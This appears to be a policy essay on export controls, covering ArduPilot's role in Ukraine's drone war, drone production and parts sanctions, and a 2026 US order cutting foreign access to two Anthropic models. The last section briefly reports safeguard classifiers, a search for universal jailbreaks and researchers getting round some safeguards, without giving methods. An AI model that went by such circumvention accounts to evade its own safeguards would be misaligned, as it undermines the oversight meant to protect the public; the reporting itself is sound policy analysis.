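ArduPilot has never depended on one company for long. Scroll.media's *Spider's Web* reports that Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired*, built an early autopilot from a Lego robotics kit, and that he and two other enthusiasts, Jordi Muñoz and Jason Short, released the first versions of ArduPilot in 2009. Anderson and Muñoz also founded a drone company, 3D Robotics. It stopped making drones in 2016 after DJI cut its prices, according to American Affairs' *Drone Policy in the U.S. and Ukraine*, but other people kept developing ArduPilot.

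The American export exemption for published software appears to cover both programs, because their code is on public websites and the exemption's two exceptions have little to do with stabilising a drone. The control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Missile Technology Control Regime also exclude software in the public domain. However, the American exemption does not cover private help with the code, so an American engineer who adapts ArduPilot for a foreign army's weapon may well need a licence.

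Ending the exemption would now achieve little. ArduPilot's code had been public for 13 years when Russia invaded Ukraine, and people all over the world have copies of it, just as they have copies of freely downloadable AI models. A new rule could restrict only later improvements made by people subject to the rule.

The developers have tried to keep their work out of weapons. ArduPilot (2018) has a code of conduct whose signatories promise not to knowingly support the weaponisation of systems that use the program. The project can reject a contribution or ban a contributor, but it cannot stop a stranger from downloading the code, so it has even less control over its users than DJI had. In a thread on the project's forum, *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a developer tells a worried user that the team can do little except refuse to support or advertise military versions.

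### From thousands a month to millions a year

In 2023 Ukraine was using up at least 10,000 drones a month, most of them from DJI, according to American Affairs. Hundreds of small producers had also started operating, many without a licence. FPV drones came into use that year because the army was short of artillery shells, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026).

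Production then grew very quickly, though published figures do not always count the same thing. OSW's *Game of drones* (2025), from a Polish research institute, estimates that Ukraine made 2.2 million drones of all types in 2024, or more than 180,000 a month. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine boosts monthly drone production by 900 percent* cites a much lower figure of 20,000 a month for the summer of 2024, rising to 200,000 a month by the summer of 2025. The 20,000 figure must either cover only some types or producers or be wrong. For FPV drones alone, Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025) reports that the defence ministry expected the army to receive 3 million in 2025, nearly 2.5 times as many as in 2024, which implies about 1.2 million in 2024, or 100,000 a month.

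The figures for 2026 are larger and harder to reconcile. In January the National Security and Defense Council said Ukraine's more than 160 manufacturers could make over 8 million FPV drones a year, though actual output may be lower. In June a senior defence ministry official gave a figure of four million drones a year (Korshak (2026), *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help*). Six weeks later President Zelensky said the country was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko (2026), *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Output cannot have grown that much in six weeks, so the two men were probably counting different things.

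Procurement figures are a better guide to production. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that deliveries to the ministry's purchasing agency by October were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025, which is a rise of about 270 percent, not the 370 percent in the headline. The agency supplied about 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025. If the same ratio applied to FPV drones and held all year, it would receive about 8.9 million in 2026. Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, gave a similar estimate of 8 to 9 million on November 27, in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. Neither figure is an independent count, and Firsov's excludes bombers, fixed-wing drones and interceptors.

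Most figures for Russian drone production come from Ukraine. Ukraine's General Staff said that Russia planned to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than the year before, and Ukrainian intelligence put the plan at 7.3 million, RBC-Ukraine reports. The General Staff's figures imply that Russia made over 4 million in 2025, more than Ukraine's army received. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, claimed that Ukraine had a 1.5-to-1 advantage in FPV drones in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone output grew 12.7% month-on-month* (2026). If Russia met its plan and Firsov is right, Ukraine's advantage in production was at most about 1.2 to 1.

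These drones are cheap enough that Ukraine can afford to lose many of them. *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) describes one success, but OSW cites estimates that 60 to 80 percent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their target, which brings the cost in drones to between $1,000 and $2,000 for each target destroyed. Fedorov, by then defence minister, said that drones made 819,737 successful strikes in 2025, all confirmed on video (Kyiv Post, *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*, 2026). That is about one successful strike for every four of the 3 million FPV drones supplied. The true rate for FPV drones was probably lower, because the total includes strikes by bomber drones, which can be reused.

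### Operation Spider's Web

On June 1, 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) launched 117 FPV drones at Russian bombers from trucks parked near their bases. One base was in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, the drones cost $600 to $1,000 each, so all 117 cost at most about $117,000.

The pilots sat outside Russia and controlled the drones through Russia's mobile phone network. This hid their signals among ordinary phone traffic. But a phone network delays both the picture and the commands, and pilots who see the picture late tend to overcorrect. ArduPilot reduced the problem by keeping each drone level, at the right height and on its heading between commands. It also kept the drones on course when pilots briefly lost the signal, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s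 Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025).

"That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy," Anderson wrote on LinkedIn below footage of the attack, as quoted in 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. He learned of the attack the same way everyone else did, because the SBU did not need to ask anyone for the program.

The SBU said at first that its drones had hit 41 aircraft, a claim that Reuters' *Analysis-Satellite imagery shows Ukraine attack destroyed and damaged Russian bombers* (2025) could not verify. The Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025* now puts the number destroyed at 41, which is a much stronger claim. Outside counts of destroyed aircraft are far lower:

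- American officials estimated around 10 destroyed and up to 20 hit, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025).
- Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, counts about a dozen destroyed, made up of seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane.
- A NATO official estimated 10 to 13 destroyed and at least 40 damaged, according to European Pravda's *NATO estimates 40 Russian aircraft hit* (2025).
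- Open-source analysts found between 12 and 23 damaged or destroyed, according to The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb*.

The NATO estimate of damaged aircraft is close to the SBU's original claim. The estimate may be right, since satellite images can miss a small hole in a wing. The claim of 41 destroyed is probably three or four times too high. Losing a dozen was still serious, because Russia no longer makes these types. Liang cites an estimate that Russia had 52 Tu-95MS bombers in service a month earlier.

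### What the software did not do

The SBU prepared the raid for 18 months. Much could have gone wrong, according to Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. A Ukrainian couple living in Chelyabinsk, a DJ and a tattoo artist, set up front companies, rented warehouses and assembled 150 drones. They hid the drones under the roofs of wooden cabins and hired Russian truck drivers who did not know what they were carrying. SBU officers secretly checked that none of the drivers had links to Russian intelligence.

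One driver noticed a cabin's roof shift, looked inside and found the drones. He phoned the husband, who worked out a story with help from the head of the SBU and told him that the cabins were hunting shelters and the drones were for watching wildlife. The driver believed it and repaired the roof. Another cabin caught fire and exploded, killing its driver. Meanwhile the pilots, some of Ukraine's best, trained for months and studied plans of the aircraft that showed where to hit them. CSIS thinks AI probably helped with aiming, but CEPA, another Washington think tank, found no direct evidence of it.

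CEPA concludes that the raid succeeded more through planning, creativity and deception than through advanced hardware. The method predates the software, and CSIS's *Relative Superiority in the Drone Age* notes that British raiding parties attacked German airfields in Egypt in 1942. Horowitz's conclusion in *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web Shows Future of Drone Warfare* is more worrying. He argues that almost any state or militant group could carry out precision strikes of this kind.

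Horowitz is right about the drones and the software, but few militant groups could run front companies in an enemy country for 18 months. If ArduPilot had not existed, the SBU would probably have used another free autopilot or paid engineers to write one, and the raid might have happened a little later. A group with no programmers would have found ArduPilot much harder to replace. Free software therefore probably helps weak attackers more than strong ones, although weak attackers would need easier targets than Siberian bomber bases.

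### Jamming and the answers to it

An ordinary FPV drone depends on radio, so both armies try to jam its signals. OSW cites estimates that jamming stopped up to 75 percent of all drones the two sides used in 2024. Pilots switched to frequencies the jammers did not cover, and the jammers' operators then added those frequencies. Russia has deployed thousands of multi-band jammers along the front. Switching to a new frequency may require only a different radio or a change of settings, but the other side can often respond as easily.

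Some drones are controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds as they fly, carrying commands to the drone and a clear picture back to the operator. Because the link does not use radio, jammers cannot affect it and hills do not block it. But these drones cost more than radio-controlled ones, need a larger battery, turn less easily and carry a smaller explosive. Russia first used them in summer 2024 and deployed them in large numbers from early 2025, when they helped push Ukrainian troops out of Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine tested its own in March 2025 and began deliveries in April.

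Ukrainian designers put more effort into onboard image guidance. The pilot picks a target, and software recognises it in the camera image and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, so jamming no longer matters. OSW judged that, as of October 2025, the technology was not ready for wide use because camera images were often too poor and the software could not reliably aim at a tank's weak spot.

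Ukraine also uses interceptor drones to stop the long-range drones that Russia sends against its cities. The Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity, says its interceptors cost less than $2,000 each and can bring down Russia's Geran drones. Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones, and by August 2026 Ukraine was looking for new interceptors to catch them, according to *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (Rushton, 2026).

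People in the drone industry often say that a new idea works for a few weeks or months before the enemy adapts. That is plausible for frequencies and software. The Russian group that modified DJI drones released new firmware about every two weeks. New hardware takes longer. About nine months passed between Russia's first fibre-optic drones and Ukraine's first deliveries. Russia needed about two and a half years to go from testing jet drones to producing 3,000 a month, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*.

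Shortages of money and parts limit Ukraine's pace. About 90 percent of the fibre-optic cable on the market comes from China, as do many other components. Russia also relies on Chinese parts, and it seems to be short of skilled pilots, since it sent elite units such as Rubikon from Kursk to other critical parts of the front.

### Rules that take years to change

The American control list kept its 30-minute endurance threshold through all of these changes, until August 2026. Most FPV drones fly for less than 30 minutes, so they were never on the list, and adding a fiber-optic cable or image guidance would not have put them there. Officials could have written a new entry for each invention, but the Bureau of Industry and Security took more than a year to complete even the relaxation that the president ordered in June 2025. By then, the two sides had gone through several rounds of measures and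 countermeasures at the front.

Ukraine's own rules also caused delays. From December 2024 suppliers had to certify that their drones met technical standards. The army had reason to want this because its drone forces were using more than 250 models of uneven quality. But the paperwork slowed purchases and created opportunities for corruption, OSW reports. In June 2025 the ministry opened an online system that let brigades in key sectors order FPV drones directly from selected manufacturers. In the first half of 2026 it approved 413 unmanned aerial systems, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine approves more than two new drone systems a day this year* (2026).

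Officials can work quickly if they approve products one at a time and delays hurt their own army. An export office has less reason to hurry, because outdated rules mainly hurt companies and their foreign customers. A rule based on the buyer's purpose does not become outdated in the same way. For example, China's ban on exporting drones for military use covers fibre-optic drones as well as ordinary ones, however difficult it is to enforce.

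### Training, supply and organisation

Russia gained the advantage in fibre-optic drones because it made them in quantity and gave them to its best units, not because it had better access to designs. Ukraine's forces had the first models in 2023, a year before Russia, but dropped the idea in favour of image guidance. The control method was also already known, since anti-tank missiles had been guided through an unwinding cable in the mid-20th century.

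A shortage of drones also held back units that already had good designs. OSW estimates that a typical Ukrainian brigade was using several hundred FPV drones a month in 2025 but needed about 2,500. Pilots' skill matters too. Ukraine had more than twenty drone schools by 2023, and the accuracy of its drones rose from 30 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024. Better equipment must account for some of that rise, and nobody seems to have separated its effect from that of training.

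The Ukrainian army also reorganised itself around drones, which an army cannot do just by downloading ArduPilot. It formed dedicated drone companies in early 2023 and a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in June 2024. Front-line units that spot a target can now often attack it themselves, without waiting for orders to pass through the chain of command.

This evidence comes from two states at war, so it is a poor guide to what a small group could do. A brigade needs thousands of drones a month and a steady supply of trained pilots to hold its part of the front, but a single attack would take only a few drones and one competent pilot, who could have learned by racing drones.

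## Sanctions and export limits on drone parts

A drone that runs free autopilot software still needs a factory-made circuit board, motors and battery. Governments may therefore be able to restrict the parts even when they cannot withdraw the design. Since 2022, Western governments have tried to block Russia from getting the electronics it uses in missiles and long-range drones. China, which makes most of the world's small-drone parts, has restricted sales to Ukraine and to at least one American manufacturer.

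Sanctions and export limits can keep drone parts from a buyer entirely, delay them, or raise their price. A Western chip found in a Russian drone shows that the restrictions did not keep out every chip, but it does not show how long the chip took to arrive or what Russia paid for it.

### Parts in the wreckage

The best public evidence on Russian weapons comes from Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation whose investigators examine wreckage in Ukraine and ask manufacturers where the parts went. Hayes (2025) sets out CAR's findings and proposes reforms in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, written for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank.

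CAR has documented more than 12,000 parts from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons since February 2022. It analysed the origin of 3,211 parts from Russian weapons. Of the missile parts, 52.5 percent were foreign and 36.2 percent Russian. Of the drone parts, 67.7 percent were foreign and 7.4 percent Russian. CAR could not determine the origin of the rest.

Foreign parts were even more common in the Shahed 136, a long-range attack drone that Iran designed and Russia now builds as the Geran. CAR examined nearly 2,000 parts from 20 of these drones and could identify the brand of just over 1,400. All but 15 of those were from companies in 13 countries other than Russia and Iran.

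American-owned brands appear on a third of the parts in Russian missiles and drones. A brand does not show where a chip was made, because many chip companies design chips but don't make them, and some of the parts were counterfeit. CAR found no evidence that the brand owners had sold such parts directly to Russia since the invasion. Russia could buy new chips similar to those in dishwashers and refrigerators, and CAR found nothing to support the popular story that it was stripping these appliances for chips. The American commerce secretary had told the Senate that story in May 2022.

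### Routes through distributors

Chip makers usually sell to distributors, who sell to other distributors and online shops. Conflict Armament Research (CAR) sent manufacturers more than 1,500 requests to trace parts, and many of the parts had passed through the same few large distributors. Parts were usually diverted at this stage or later. Most of the middlemen had no direct link to the Russian, Iranian or North Korean authorities and were simply trading for profit.

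Since the invasion, many of the supply trails have started in or passed through China or Hong Kong. A Hong Kong company needs no physical office, and its owner can live elsewhere. KB Navis, which makes satellite-navigation units for Russian missiles, used to buy equipment from a European subsidiary. Those purchases stopped immediately after the invasion, while its trade with a company in China rose. JSC Morion, another Russian supplier, came under American sanctions in October 2024 and European ones in February 2025. It kept importing through a Chinese company that the United States had sanctioned but the EU had not.

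Manufacturers can do little on their own to keep their parts out of weapons. One European company, whose signal relay was found in a North Korean missile, told Conflict Armament Research (CAR) that it cannot tell who finally buys the relay because the part has many civilian uses, carries no serial number and passes through many distributors.

Western governments have drawn up a Common High Priority List of goods that Russia is especially likely to seek. The list, which now has 50 customs categories, directs exporters' attention to goods that other rules already cover, but is not itself a control list. More than 90 percent of the parts in CAR's sample fell within it, so officials have identified the right kinds of goods. Controlling them is difficult because factories outside the participating countries make many of the same things.

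Hayes recommends stronger end-use controls instead of longer control lists. A government could require a licence for any item, listed or not, if the exporter knew, had been told or had reason to suspect that it was intended for a prohibited use. The rule could start with drone parts and expand later. He also wants distributors to take more responsibility, since they often lack the information that would let a manufacturer recognise a suspicious order. Hayes concedes that his proposal would not cover parts from countries outside the scheme, which he calls a growing problem.

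### What sanctions changed

The clearest effect appears in a Kh-69 cruise missile that Ukrainian forces recovered in August 2024. CAR found manufacture dates on many of its parts. Russian companies had made 29 percent of the parts dated 2021, but 90 percent of those dated 2023 and 94 percent of those dated 2024. Sanctions had apparently cut off most new foreign parts for this missile, or had at least led its makers not to rely on them. Russia still built it between April and June 2024, partly with foreign parts that were several years old. One missile cannot show whether the same happened across the arsenal.

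In its drones, Russia seems to have replaced Western parts mainly with Chinese ones. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukrainian military intelligence examined drone wreckage and found more Chinese parts than American or Swiss ones, with markedly more Chinese circuit boards and navigation modules than before. RBC-Ukraine's *Chinese components make up 70% of Russian drones and missiles* (2025) reports that Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, put the Chinese share at 70 percent for drones and missiles together and said it had grown since 2022. His figure is not directly comparable with CAR's, because a Chinese supplier may also sell American-branded chips.

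One Russian reconnaissance drone consisted entirely of Chinese parts, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals data on new Russian recon drone*. Nearly half of the parts came from CUAV Technology, which had announced in October 2022 that it would limit sales to both Russia and Ukraine. The announcement seems to have been no more effective than DJI's sales halt.

There is little sign that the controls caused long delays. Ukrainian forces recovered a Shahed in April 2023 that contained a voltage converter made in China that January. This is evidence only of how quickly a Chinese part could reach Ukraine in a drone, but KB Navis also found a new supplier without an obvious gap.

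Sanctions also didn't prevent a huge increase in output. Hayes cites an estimate that Russia made at least 4,700 Shahed-type drones in the first eight months of 2024, or about 590 a month. In October 2025 it launched about 5,300, roughly nine times that monthly figure, according to CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October*. Russia might have built even more without sanctions. CSIS argues that factory output now shapes Russia's air campaign more than battlefield planning does. If so, even a small shortage of parts would mean fewer attacks.

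Sanctions probably raised Russia's costs, but the increase can't be measured from chip markings, which identify only the manufacturer. Russian buyers had to pay more middlemen, as they did after DJI's halt. Russia also now makes parts that it used to import, probably at a higher cost, since it would likely have made them earlier if that had been cheaper. The evidence therefore suggests that sanctions achieved some denial in the case of the Kh-69, caused little lasting delay, and raised costs by an amount that nobody outside Russia can measure well. For Shahed-type drones, sanctions mainly led to a change of supplier.

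### Chinese limits on sales to Ukraine and the West

China's position in small drones is much stronger. Tollast (2025) reports in *Drones*, a study for the British think tank RUSI, that China produces about 90 percent of the world's neodymium, a metal used in the powerful magnets inside drone motors. It also dominates the supply of germanium, which is used in thermal camera lenses. A hobbyist can make the motors at home, but the head of Unusual Machines, an American drone company, told Tollast that the hard part is making 10,000 identical ones at a low price.

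Ukrainian manufacturers were already struggling to get Chinese flight controllers by February 2024, and China tightened its rules again that September. *Building the Arsenal*, a Ukrainian study by the Snake Island Institute, reports that in practice the new rules also limited parcel-post shipments of ordinary small motors and cameras, which are not on China's control list. In December 2024, Tollast reports, China stopped batteries from reaching Skydio, an American drone maker. Of these cases, this comes closest to outright denial, though it involved only one company and one part.

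Export limits have delayed Ukraine's supply of drone parts and raised their cost. The Snake Island Institute surveyed 30 Ukrainian manufacturers in 2025 and found that 12 had experienced delays in deliveries from China, while 29 were still importing parts from there. The institute's customs data show that China still directly supplied about 38 percent of Ukraine's imported drone parts, by value, in the first half of 2025. This contradicts the institute's statement that the September rules effectively cut off supply.

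Some parts had tripled in price by February 2024. By mid-2025 Chinese suppliers were asking double or more for many items, citing the cost and risk of export licences. Yet Oleksii Babenko, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Vyriy, says that buying through a third country adds only 1 or 2 percent to the price and that delays are the bigger problem. Both accounts can be true if most of the increase came from scarcity rather than middlemen's fees. Demand was also rising rapidly, so the restrictions probably do not explain the whole increase.

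Many Ukrainians believe that China favours Russia. DroneXL's *China vs. Ukraine* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation, reaches the same conclusion. Ukraine and Russia both buy Chinese parts, however, and suppliers schedule factory visits so that customers from the two countries do not meet. Ukrainian buyers of fibre-optic cable told The Economist that Russians had outbid them after a seller had accepted their offer.

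Direct drone shipments understate how much Ukraine relied on China. In the first half of 2024, China shipped $14.5 million worth of drones directly to Russia, 72 times as much as it shipped directly to Ukraine, according to Tollast, which puts Ukraine's share at about $200,000. But Ukraine was by then mostly buying parts and assembling its own drones. It imported $135 million worth of parts in 2024, and almost 90 percent of those that arrived from January to May came directly from China. Chinese companies also reportedly sold at least $67 million worth of parts and materials to sanctioned Russian drone producers in 2023 and 2024. China was an essential supplier to both sides, and these figures cannot show how much more it would have sold to Ukraine without the restrictions.

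### Ukrainian substitutes

China's direct share of Ukraine's imported drone parts fell to 28 percent in the first eight months of 2026, according to the Associated Press story *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (ABC News, 2026). The real fall is smaller because many parts that customs officers record as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China.

Ukraine has also begun to make more of its own parts. Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues estimated the Ukrainian-made share of each type of part in Ukrainian drones and other unmanned systems in late 2025. They relied on manufacturers' reports, so the numbers are approximate.

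| Part | Made in Ukraine | Main inputs still imported |
|---|---|---|
| Airframes | 85% | Carbon fibre |
| Control receivers and transmitters | 70% | Chips, circuit boards |
| Analogue video transmitters | 55% | Chips, circuit boards |
| Flight and speed controllers | 25% | Chips, circuit boards |
| Thermal cameras | 14% | Sensors, lenses |
| Motors | 12% | Magnets, bearings |

Some companies have gone much further. Babenko told the Associated Press that Vyriy bought nearly 90 percent of its parts from China three years ago and now gets 70 to 80 percent from Ukrainian makers. But a motor made in Ukraine with a Chinese magnet counts as Ukrainian, so the dependence on China has partly moved from finished parts to materials.

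Ukraine's own tax rules have slowed the shift away from Chinese parts. A 2023 law exempted finished drone parts from import duty and value added tax, but not the magnets and other inputs that a Ukrainian factory needs to make them. Importing a Chinese motor could therefore be cheaper than making one in Ukraine. Component makers told Savchii and colleagues that they could produce more with steady orders, but drone makers often prefer Chinese parts because they are cheaper and available in large quantities.

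Thermal cameras are especially hard to replace. *Ukraine uses up Europe's yearly supply of thermal sensors* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine uses as many thermal sensors in about five months as Europe makes in a year. European factories would therefore have to more than double their output just to supply Ukraine. Two Ukrainian firms plan to build sensor plants in the West. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026) reported on December 1 that the partnership between the two camera and autonomy companies expects to release its first thermal cameras in 2027. Until such projects deliver, a Chinese cut-off would leave Ukraine "blinded", as an executive at Odd Systems told the Associated Press.

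Besides improving security, domestic production speeds up design changes. A Ukrainian factory can redesign a part within days when troops at the front need it, while a change can take months to pass through a foreign supply chain.

### Generic chips and concentrated factories

The STM32, a processor common in hobby flight controllers, shows why it is hard to deny chips to a country's drone makers. Ukraine's defence ministry found one in Russia's Molniya attack drone, but the same processor goes into many civilian products. Its European maker, STMicroelectronics, has expanded production in China, and a Chinese company sells a comparable chip. Russian drone makers could switch to that chip if every Western distributor refused to supply Russia. Buyers also often do not know where their chips were made. In a 2024 American survey of 200 companies, 44 percent could not determine whether their products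 contained chips from Chinese factories.

Like chips, magnets are small and generic, but few countries can make them cheaply. A specialist told Tollast that non-Chinese magnets for drones would cost ten times as much. Europe expected to make only about 2,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in 2025, with the first orders going to carmakers. China can therefore restrict magnet exports at the source, while Western governments have to track chips through a chain of resellers.

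The evidence from Ukraine suggests that export limits can delay drone makers and raise their costs, but it doesn't show that limits can deny them parts, because China has not tried a complete cut-off. A cut-off would be far more serious. Oleksandr Yakovenko of TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian drone maker, estimates that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by up to 60 percent and reduce production by a similar amount. On a fixed budget, a 60 percent rise in costs would reduce output by only 37.5 percent, so his estimate seems to include shortages as well as higher prices. Yakovenko has an interest in keeping cheap parts available, but other executives agreed that the switch was not viable.

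Using this power fully would also hurt China, because its factories would lose customers and foreign competitors would get the steady orders they now lack. More than three-quarters of the manufacturers that the Snake Island Institute surveyed already planned to stop using Chinese parts.

Russia has also secured its supply by buying factories. Yakovenko was negotiating for the entire output of a Chinese plant that made 100,000 motors a month when Russian buyers bought the plant. Russians also bought production lines from one of Vyriy's suppliers to move them to Russia, and the supplier then had motors to spare for Ukraine. Once the lines are in Russia, Chinese export rules no longer apply to the motors they make, although Russia may still need Chinese magnets for those motors.

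## The US order of June 2026 against foreign use of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and within hours nobody outside the company could use either. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the first enforcement of export controls against access to an AI model. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can cut off every customer at once, whereas China can stop selling drone motors but cannot switch off the ones it has already sold.

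### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable and Mythos share an underlying model. When Anthropic launched them on June 9, anyone could use Fable, but smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each conversation for misuse. If they detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at model extraction, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Mythos came without the cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small vetted group of organisations that defend or run important software.

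Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic said that probably nobody could rule such methods out. Only these safeguards separated a product on general sale from a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell openly.

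### Eighteen days in June

The administration had tried to get Anthropic to hold back the new models, an official told Axios' *Scoop*. Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Events moved quickly after that:

- **June 12:** At 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person could have either model. The company disabled both for all customers that night.
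- **June 26:** A second letter let a list of American companies and agencies use Mythos, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own.
- **June 30:** A third letter lifted the licence requirement for both models.
- **July 1:** Fable returned worldwide.

The first letter did not mention American users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut them off too because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because an address may show that a user is in Texas but not that she is an Indian engineer on a temporary visa. Many requests also came from other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned those companies that a foreign employee might be using a controlled model through a sales or coding tool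 that sent it requests.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It was still the cautious response. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault, so a company can be liable even if a user deceives it, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. The letter of June 26 suggests that a narrower order would have been workable. It named organisations, which Anthropic could identify, and gave their foreign staff access. That method works for a few vetted institutions but not for a consumer product.

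The government attached conditions to Fable's return. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

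### The is-informed letter

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, in which its Bureau of Industry and Security tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a regulation. The Bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letter to Anthropic was confidential until Bloomberg published it on June 16.

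S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but the Bureau does not need their sign-off to issue an is-informed letter. It was thus easier for the Bureau to stop Anthropic from serving the whole world than it normally is to approve a single licensed sale.

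The letter cited two legal provisions. One is a section of the 2018 export control statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd to cite this regulation, because it concerns a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the letter covered foreigners from every country. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

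The order was formally an end-use control, but it worked more like a control list because it named two products and applied equally to a Canadian accountant and a Russian intelligence officer.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export law plainly covers the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Sending the weights abroad would have been an export, and showing them to a foreign engineer in California would probably have been a deemed export. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights could therefore deny access to some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The second letter, sent two weeks after the first, removed this difficulty by exempting Anthropic's foreign staff.

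Ordinary customers are a harder case because they receive only answers, never the weights. The deemed-export rule applies to a "release" of technology or source code, and *Harvard Law Review* gives three reasons to doubt that an answer from Fable is one:

1. In its 2016 rule the Bureau said that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.
2. The Bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations.
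3. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, although a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from it.

The third point bears on the government's best counterargument, that foreign laboratories can use model extraction. Anthropic itself has complained about Chinese companies doing this. But if the chance of slow and imperfect copying does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make an AI model's answers a release.

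The government might have done better to control the models' answers. The regulations define technology by its content, as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An answer that explained how to build such an item could qualify, whether a person or a model wrote it. *Just Security* reports that the Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers straightforward questions, and every model produced information that probably fell under the stricter rules for arms in at least one category. Nobody tested the answers by building anything from them. On this theory, the developer is the exporter because it decides who gets access, and the foreign user is only the recipient. However, Lutnick's letter controlled the models as a whole and identified no dangerous category of answer.

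In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such use. That inference is reasonable, though legislators also pass bills to settle doubts about what existing law covers.

Anthropic might also have argued that Fable was exempt as published software. *Harvard Law Review* calls this argument plausible, but it looks doubtful because the exemption covers software that people may freely pass on, and no customer had a copy of Fable. Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23, arguing among other things that the models count as informational materials, which another statute protects from sanctions. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never decide the main question.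 Similarly, new encryption rules came out before Daniel Bernstein's case could be reheard.

The government had a sound claim over the weights but a weak one over ordinary use. The weakness of the second claim did not help customers, because Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening despite disagreeing with it, and a lawsuit could hardly have restored access sooner than negotiation did.

### The January 2025 rule on model weights

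The Commerce Department once had a published rule for AI models. The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in its last days, on January 13, 2025, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025). Most of the debate was about the framework's limits on chip exports, which varied across three tiers of countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that the framework also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time.

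| | January 2025 rule | June 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| What it controlled | Weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations | Two named models, including their use as a service |
| Open-weight models | Exempt | Not covered |
| Allies | Exception for companies based in some allied countries | No exception |
| Form | Published regulation | Private letter to one company |
| End | Dropped in May 2025 | Lifted after 18 days |

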